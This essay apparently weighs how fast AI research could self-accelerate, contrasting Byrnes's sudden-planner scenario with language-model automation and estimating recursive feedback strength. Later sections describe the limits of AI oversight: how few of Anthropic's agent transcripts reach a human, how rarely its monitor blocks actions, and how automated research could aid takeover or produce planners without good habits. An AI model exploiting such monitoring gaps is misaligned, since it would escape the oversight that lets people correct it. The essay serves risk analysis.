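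Seth Herd, who worked for years in a laboratory that models the cortex, agrees that a system that learns efficiently could improve rapidly with little warning. But he hopes that such systems will "learn badly before they learn well", and that people who watch one learn will take the danger seriously. Byrnes answered that such systems have been learning badly for decades, as toy models that hardly anybody notices. He thinks that by the time one of them does something important that language models can't do more cheaply, it will be almost superintelligent.

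As language models improve, a planning agent has to do more before it impresses anyone. If Byrnes is right about the algorithm, progress in language models therefore shortens the warning people would get about planning agents.

Greenblatt put the chance of an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario at about 3%. In that version, a small team with less computing power than 32 data-centre chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group builds powerful AI. Byrnes's own range for this transition extends to two years, so rejecting the two-week version doesn't refute him. But the short takeoff depends heavily on his premises about the algorithm and the computing power, which are still guesses.

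### Small improvements to training software

Language models have a different advantage because they can already edit the kind of software that trains them. METR tested this on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, or about 4% faster per improvement. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% speedup, much of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models an already heavily optimised version and up to $10,000 to spend, and their contributions were small. At METR's assumed wage, people would achieve a speedup of about 4% for that amount.

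*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI improving an algorithm to a robot that so far picks only the lowest apples, meaning the easiest improvements. Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

### How much research does Claude do?

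Anthropic publishes figures on how much of its research Claude does, using a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. The ratings are rough because Anthropic used its own models to make them from Slack messages and other internal records.

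Something similar is happening at OpenAI. A chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows that the company's daily spending on coding agents for the median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

These figures measure activity, and progress may rise much less. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives one likely reason, which is that people now can't review the code as fast as Claude writes it. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, while everything else stays the same. The whole project then goes only

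$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/8} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast. Even if the code took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast.

### When would the feedback run away?

Whether AI research speeds up without limit depends on how much further improvement each improvement causes. Suppose AI contributes a first gain of $g$, and every gain leads to another one $r$ times as large. If $r$ is below 1, the total is

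$$g + rg + r^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

If each gain leads to another half its size, the gains shrink toward zero and their total approaches twice the first gain. If each leads to another 1.1 times its size, the total grows without limit, reaching about 16 times the first gain after 10 rounds and more than 1,100 times after 50.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of this feedback for language models by multiplying three numbers:

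$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gained per unit of ability} \times \text{ability gained from better algorithms}$$

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both roughly triple each year, so this number is about 1. The paper measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and this makes the last number about 6.5. The product exceeds 1 if one more point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15%, since $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the product to exceed 1, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

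Nobody has measured that directly, but Anthropic's staff have reported being about four times as productive with Claude. The benefit was close to zero in early 2025, and the index had risen 16 points since then, so productivity grew by about 9% per point. That implies a feedback strength of about 0.59, which means a first gain would grow to about 2.4 times its size and then stop.

Both figures could easily be wrong, so the 9% isn't comfortably below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think staff very probably overestimated the benefit. If staff were only twice as productive, the strength would be 0.28. But another estimate listed in the paper has algorithms improving tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the strength would be about 1.2, and the feedback would run away. Cunningham and colleagues also think that each point on the index is worth more research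 than it used to be.

Shortages, for example of computing power, could weaken the feedback even after it passes 1. By one estimate in the paper, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs, so a million AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for the same chips. AI might also get much better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but not at running a business. Such narrow acceleration could still matter for takeover, because it is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer worked.

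### Do language models have a ceiling near human level?

If Byrnes is right that language models can't get far beyond what people already know, they would soon run out of ways to improve themselves through automated research.

But RLVR gives language models something like AlphaZero's cycle wherever a computer can check their work. A proof checker can verify a proof that no one has written before, so human knowledge doesn't set the limit. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence that any ceiling is above the level of a typical mathematician.

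AI research is harder to check, but there is some evidence there too. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Leading models also generally do better at optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, although they often fail at complex debugging. None of this shows that they can invent a new kind of AI. There may still be a limit to how good they can get at work that nobody can check quickly, such as choosing a research direction that will produce results in five years.

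### How much warning would people get?

Planning agents could improve gradually, as Greenblatt expects of any new kind of AI, or suddenly, as Byrnes expects. Which of these happens matters a lot for overseeing them.

| | Language models automate research | Planners improve gradually | Planners improve suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Months or years of rising figures, if companies share them | About six months to a few years | Two years at most, perhaps less than a week |
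| Computing power | Huge data centres | Large clusters at first | Between one gaming card and about ten data-centre chips |
| Who could do it | A few companies | Probably large companies first | Tens of thousands of groups |
| Does today's alignment work carry over? | Much of it | Some, if the planner includes a language model | Little |

With language models, the warning is only useful if people have time to act on it. If the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from four months to one, a model that went through a two-month safety test would be two doublings out of date by the end. Outsiders also depend on what companies tell them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR noted that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic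 says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic has since said it will give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

Even with full access, people can read only a small part of what the agents do. Anthropic had about 30,000 of them working at any one time in August. Its monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

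Governments can at least inspect large data centres. Anthropic wants a verifiable way for companies in several countries to slow down or pause together, which would be much easier to arrange while training requires equipment that is hard to hide. Byrnes thinks that knowing about every large data centre would help only slightly with the planning agents he expects. Stopping thousands of researchers from experimenting with small models would be very hard, and he considers it too unlikely to be worth discussing.

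He is also pessimistic about using the new AIs to help make themselves safe. He thinks that once they could do useful alignment research, they would find it much easier to invent superintelligence. He therefore wants people to work on the problem now, and because there is no such AI to test yet, part of that work would be studying the human brain. If Greenblatt is right, researchers could test weaker planners first and learn from their failures.

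### Language models could invent the planners

Language models might also discover the algorithm Byrnes is worried about. He expects them to be only useful tools in that search, like the software libraries researchers already use. He isn't sure he would care if they discovered it by themselves, because he is mainly concerned with what happens afterwards.

Language-model agents could greatly shorten the search for the algorithm. Suppose finding it takes 2,000 researcher-years. A hundred people would need 20 years, while 30,000 agents that each did a tenth of a researcher's work would need eight months. Research doesn't divide up this neatly, and Byrnes doubts that language models can build up new concepts at all. But if he is right that the algorithm needs little computing power, the agents could test their ideas on toy models without waiting for chips. Automatic tests could also check whether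 a new algorithm learned a toy task faster than the old one, and language models do best at work that can be checked this way.

A safe language model, one that had kept every good habit it learned from human text, could still design a planner with none of those habits. This would probably happen inside a large company, where people could read the research records, which is better than someone doing it alone and unobserved. But it isn't obvious why Anthropic's monitor, which blocked about 1 in 47,000 decisions by the company's agents in August, would block this work, since the company would have asked the agents to look for a better learning algorithm.
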